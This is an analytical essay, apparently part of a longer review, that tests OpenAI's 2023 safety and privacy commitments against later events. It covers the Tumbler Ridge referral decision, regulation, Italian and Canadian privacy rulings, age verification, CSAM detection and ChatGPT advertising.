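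The monitoring that the post described had therefore worked, at least at first. Software flagged the account and employees reviewed it, about a dozen of them according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026). Some recommended a report to the police, but OpenAI's leadership overruled them. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, explained that the reviewers had not identified "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral.

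The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT either. OpenAI has a system for spotting people who return after a ban, but it learned of her second account only after her name became public. A ban can even make an attack harder to prevent, because the company can no longer monitor a user it had reason to watch.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its criteria some months before the letter. The new criteria allowed for people who pose a danger without specifying a target, a method and a date, and OpenAI would have referred the June account under them. The post had promised this kind of learning, but the change did not affect a case the company had already closed. O'Leary did not say whether OpenAI had reviewed the accounts it had banned under the old rule, which would have been the obvious way to apply the lesson.

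In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. A few days later, OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a statement on violence that describes the process. Automated systems flag conversations, and trained staff read them in context. The more worrying cases are investigated further, and mental health experts advise on the difficult ones. If the staff find an imminent and credible risk to others, OpenAI notifies the police.

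That is much more informative than the 2023 statement's mention of a "robust system to monitor for abuse". But the newer statement doesn't say how many accounts OpenAI flags, bans or refers, so outsiders still can't judge how well the system works. It also doesn't mention Tumbler Ridge. Maggie Harrison Dupré, in *OpenAI Just Published an Absolutely Bizarre Blog Post*, pointed out that the statement appeared while reporters were asking OpenAI about seven lawsuits by victims' families, which became public the next day. She thought it read as if violence linked to ChatGPT were still hypothetical.

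More lawsuits followed in September. Teachers, students and a principal who were at the school accused OpenAI of a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). British Columbia then sued in California, asserting that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) describes the claims as unsafe product design and negligence.

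Nobody can know what the police would have done with a report eight months before the attack. A lower threshold would also send police to the homes of some people who discuss violence with a chatbot only because they are writing fiction or venting anger, and OpenAI had good reason to take that seriously. Even so, the case exposes a weakness in the post's second premise that the GPT-4o update did not. OpenAI could withdraw a flattering model within days and leave most users no worse off. In this case, it saw the warning but misjudged it, and it changed its rule too late to help the eight victims.

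### The call for regulation

In the post, OpenAI called for regulation and for worldwide governance "so no one cuts corners to get ahead", but it didn't propose a particular rule. Altman was more specific on 16 May 2023, when he testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In his written testimony, which cited the post, he suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for models above a certain level of capability. He told the senators that a new agency should be able to grant such licences and take them away.

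OpenAI has been less keen on actual bills. In August 2024 it opposed California's SB 1047, which would have made developers of the most expensive models write safety plans and submit to outside audits. It argued mainly that such rules should come from the federal government, which was consistent with Altman's testimony. The governor vetoed the bill the following month. But in March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal agencies. Two months later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. A licence that an agency can withhold is a form of government approval, so this is hard to read as anything but a reversal.

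The laws that did pass rely mostly on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risks from those models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't. None of the three laws requires a developer to get a licence before releasing a chatbot.

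They also differ in what they count as a disaster. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. The Tumbler Ridge attack falls below that threshold. The European definition of a serious incident is much wider and includes one person's death if an AI system led to it, even indirectly.

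## What happened to the promises on children and privacy

In 2023, licences for AI models were only a proposal, but privacy law already applied to OpenAI. Regulators in Italy and Canada could therefore check parts of the post against that law.

OpenAI wrote that users had to be 18 or older, or 13 or older with a parent's approval, and that it was "looking into verification options". It used Safer, a product of the child-protection non-profit Thorn, to detect and review known child sexual abuse material that people tried to upload to its image tools, and to report it to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

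OpenAI made loosely worded privacy commitments to filter training data and answer deletion requests. It also said that it trained its models to reject requests for private individuals' information. Its denial that it used data for advertising or profiling was much firmer.

### Italy's conditions and the fine

On 11 April 2023, six days after the post, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, agreed to suspend its order against ChatGPT if OpenAI met nine conditions. Most were due by 30 April. By then, OpenAI had to explain to users and non-users how it trained on their data, let them object to that use, and correct or erase false information about them. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data. When the service reopened, OpenAI had to ask all users in Italy for their age, and it had to start verifying ages by 30 September.

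ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. OpenAI had added an age gate that asked new users for their date of birth but did not verify it, although *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) listed a tool to verify users' ages among the changes. The gate turned away anyone who entered an age under 13 and required those aged 13 to 17 to confirm that a parent had agreed, but a child could get in by typing an earlier birth year. This was looser than the Garante's condition, which called for a gate that kept out everyone who declared an age under 18.

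In May, OpenAI suggested five ways to verify age, including credit card checks and Italy's public digital identity system. On 29 September, a day before the deadline, it told the Garante that it had chosen an outside company, Yoti. Users would either show an identity document or take a selfie, from which Yoti's software would estimate their age with an average error of 1.79 years, enough for a 12-year-old to pass for nearly 14.

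The two sides also disagreed about a campaign to tell Italians that OpenAI had probably used their data. The Garante wanted to agree on the content in advance and to run the campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI instead arranged an interview with Mira Murati in *La Repubblica* and bought space in two newspapers, without the regulator's agreement.

In November 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered a six-month media campaign. According to the Tribunale di Roma, it accused the company of five violations:

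- not reporting the March 2023 data leak to the Garante;
- not identifying a legal basis before it began training on personal data;
- giving people inadequate information about that use;
- having no system to verify ages;
- not running the earlier campaign as ordered.

Inaccurate output, one of the Garante's original objections, was not on the list. OpenAI's own paperwork did not help its case on the second violation. The company told the Garante that it relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that does not require consent. But the first draft of its data protection impact assessment, the document in which a company assesses the risks to people's data, was dated 24 February 2023, almost three months after ChatGPT opened to the public.

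### Why the court annulled the fine

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. On 18 March 2026, the court accepted the first, that the Garante was the wrong regulator, and did not examine the other nine. It therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken privacy law.

The GDPR has a "one-stop shop" for companies that handle data across several EU countries. The regulator in the country where the company has its main or only European base takes the lead, and the others work through it. When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI had no such base, so any national regulator could act. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission formally recognised it on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante had opened its case for a penalty.

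The judge relied on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators. The opinion advises that a pending case should move to the new lead regulator if the company acquires a European base before a final decision. The Garante issued its decision nine months after Ireland's recognition, by which time the case should have moved.

The Garante had argued that it could keep handling violations that were complete by February 2024, and it had sent Ireland its files on the continuing ones. The judge found no basis for this distinction, which would also have forced a court to study the violations in detail just to work out which regulator could hear the case. Still, she accepted that the Garante had been entitled to open the proceedings, and made each side bear its own costs because the questions were new.

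It is unclear whether anyone will now rule on ChatGPT's launch. The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026), presumes that the Irish regulator will take up the alleged violations. Legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga, whose analysis appears in PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026), doubt that the regulator has power over conduct that ended before it became the lead regulator. The Rome court gave the law firm's view some support by saying the case should have gone to Ireland, but it can't make the Irish regulator pursue it.

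The Garante could appeal the annulment to Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, but the case timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026) lists no appeal.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) has shown more interest in OpenAI's newer products. McCann FitzGerald's *DPC Annual Report 2025* (2026) notes that the commission reviewed ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks for users, and obtained clearer information for users before the feature's European launch in July 2025. The formal inquiry into AI training that the firm describes concerns X's chatbot, Grok. On 4 December 2026, the commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) announced that several companies, which it did not name, had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could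 read.

The temporary order had more effect than the fine. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) notes that within weeks the order had led OpenAI to publish a privacy notice and offer a way to opt out of training. The fine was Europe's only final decision on the launch period of generative AI, but it left no ruling on OpenAI's conduct.

### What the Canadian regulators found

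Canada's federal privacy commissioner and the privacy regulators of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta jointly investigated GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models that the post compared. They interviewed OpenAI employees, some at the company's San Francisco headquarters, and tested ChatGPT in a laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026). The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarizes their findings, which bear on each of the post's claims about personal information.

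**Removing personal information "where feasible".** Before training the two models on web text, OpenAI removed a few categories of website, such as pornographic and dark-web sites, along with duplicates and material that broke its rules. It also told the Garante in 2023 that it excluded sites with large volumes of personal data. But the Canadian regulators found the sources still included social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health, their politics and their children. More than 99% of the material for this first stage of training came from the open web, and the regulators judged the collection too broad.

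The regulators were more lenient about training on users' chats. OpenAI had separated the chats from people's accounts and filtered them, and the regulators accepted that the benefits were in proportion to the remaining risk. Even so, three of the four offices said OpenAI should have asked users for express consent.

OpenAI has since built a tool that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in web text before training. This suggests that personal details can be filtered out more thoroughly than they were from GPT-4's training data, though that may not have been possible when OpenAI trained the model.

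**Refusing requests about private individuals.** OpenAI said it had trained both models to withhold private or sensitive information, even if a search engine would find it. The regulators objected that its categories were narrower than the law's, which also include opinions and rumours about a person. A model that behaved as trained could still repeat something damaging.

**Deleting data on request.** OpenAI told the regulators that it could not remove a person's information from a trained model. Training repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers, and no single one holds a person's record that the company could erase. When OpenAI accepts a request, it leaves the existing model unchanged, but it puts the person's details on a blocklist, which stops ChatGPT from displaying them, and filters them out of future training.

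OpenAI filters personal information from the model's answers only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person asking, which is often impossible for someone with a common name. In the post, OpenAI had written of requests to delete information "from our systems", and few readers would have understood that to mean a filter on the model's answers.

OpenAI had tested its models' answers on subjects like mathematics and history but had never assessed how accurate they were about people, some of whom ChatGPT has falsely accused of crimes. The regulators quoted an OpenAI co-founder, who had said that the company's biggest worry before releasing ChatGPT was that the model made things up. OpenAI released it anyway because limited tests suggested that it was "a bit more factual and safe than other models".

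OpenAI maintained that it had complied with the law in most respects. But it told the regulators that it had retired GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and that its current models used the new filter. It had added web search with links to sources, so users could check an answer, and it had introduced tests of GPT-5's answers about notable people. It could also block a single detail about a public figure without blocking the rest.

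The company then agreed to further measures, some due within three months of the report and others within six. One was to warn people who use ChatGPT without an account, before they type anything, that OpenAI may train its models on their chats. Another was to test whether the models could refuse to give the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives. Both deadlines have passed, and OpenAI must send the regulators evidence of its progress every quarter until it has met all its commitments.

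The offices found the complaints justified but disagreed about whether these measures were enough:

| Office | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Federal | Resolved, on condition that OpenAI keeps its commitments |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Unresolved |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on purposes, individual rights and accountability; unresolved on consent and data retention; no finding on openness or accuracy |

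The federal office interpreted its law flexibly and reasoned that the public now knows more about how companies train AI. It can only make recommendations. British Columbia and Alberta have laws with stricter wording on consent, and their regulators concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for the data it scraped from the web and could not obtain it. Better filtering only partly addresses this objection.

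### From a declared age to a predicted one

Outside Italy, OpenAI continued to rely mainly on users' declared ages. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued the company in San Francisco. They alleged that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without anyone intervening. OpenAI acknowledged at the time that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

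In its formal defence that November, OpenAI denied responsibility. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken its terms, which barred anyone under 18 from using the service without a parent's consent. OpenAI had set out this rule in the post but had done little to enforce it, so citing it is a weak answer to parents who say they didn't know what their son was using ChatGPT for.

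OpenAI introduced parental controls at the end of September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours or switch off features such as voice and image generation. The parent may also receive an alert if the system detects signs that the teenager is in serious distress. The controls do not help a teenager who never links an account or who claims to be an adult.

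OpenAI began rolling out age prediction widely in January 2026 to identify those users. The system estimates whether someone is under 18 from signals such as the account's age, when the person is active, how they use ChatGPT and the age they gave. If it judges that the user is probably a minor, ChatGPT applies stricter rules on content such as graphic violence and sexual role play. Adults mistaken for minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

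OpenAI launched the system without giving error rates, either for the minors it misses or for the adults it wrongly flags. Suppose that 100,000 of a million users are minors, and that the system misses 10% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the adults. It would treat 10,000 minors as adults and restrict 45,000 adults. OpenAI could set the system to flag more users, which would catch more minors but also restrict more adults.

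These mistakes matter more as the rules for teenagers and adults diverge. OpenAI's *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* says the company puts teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, while an adult should be able to have a flirtatious conversation or get help with a story that depicts suicide. ConnectSafely's *AI for youth shouldn't just be powerful, it must be safe* reports that OpenAI has also backed a proposed Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, arguing that lawmakers did not have chatbots in mind when they wrote existing online safety laws.

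Age prediction also puts two of the post's promises in conflict. To protect children, OpenAI now estimates adults' ages from their behaviour, which is a limited form of the profiling it said it did not do. Asking everybody for identity documents instead would be more accurate but would require people to hand over much more sensitive data.

### Detecting child sexual abuse material

The post's narrow claim about child sexual abuse material has held up better. OpenAI (2024) repeated it a year later in a safety update, again naming Thorn's Safer. US law requires companies to report such material once they know about it but doesn't require them to search for it, so OpenAI's scanning was voluntary.

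Matching works by comparing fingerprints of images:

1. Trained reviewers confirm that an image shows abuse, and software reduces it to a short code called a hash.
2. When someone uploads a file, the software calculates its hash and compares it with the list of known ones.
3. If they match, the company reviews the file and reports it.

An ordinary hash changes completely if someone alters one pixel. A perceptual hash describes the visual pattern, so it stays nearly the same when an image is resized or compressed. Matching either kind of hash finds only images that somebody has already identified as abusive. It misses new photographs, newly generated images and written descriptions of abuse, and it can miss heavily edited copies of known images. OpenAI has since added a classifier from Thorn that estimates whether an unfamiliar image is abusive. The classifier catches some of the images that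 hash matching misses, but it also makes mistakes.

OpenAI sent the national center 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, compared with 947 in the first half of 2024. The increase shows that the problem was much larger than the earlier count had indicated. Abuse may not have risen by the same factor, because ChatGPT had gained many users and more ways to upload images, and OpenAI had widened its detection.

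### Advertising in ChatGPT

In February 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT with adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan, Go. According to its published rules for the test, OpenAI matched ads to the topic of the current conversation, the user's past chats and their earlier responses to ads. Users could turn off personalization based on their history.

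OpenAI said that it did not sell users' data, and that advertisers could not see chats, memories or personal details, only totals such as how many people had viewed or clicked on an ad. It also said it would not show ads to users who said they were under 18 or whom it predicted to be minors, or place ads next to sensitive subjects such as health and politics. A minor whom the age-prediction system classified as an adult could still see ads.

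The advertising claim in the post is therefore no longer true. OpenAI might reply that the claim was about training data, since it follows a description of what the models learn from. But the same paragraph gives people's conversations with ChatGPT as its example, and OpenAI now uses those to choose ads. Using someone's past chats to work out which products might interest them also fits the GDPR's definition of profiling, which includes automated use of personal data to assess a person's interests or behaviour.

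OpenAI wrote, in the present tense, that it does not use data for advertising. There is no evidence that this was false in April 2023, and OpenAI never promised that it would stay true. But the post, including that sentence, is still on the company's website.
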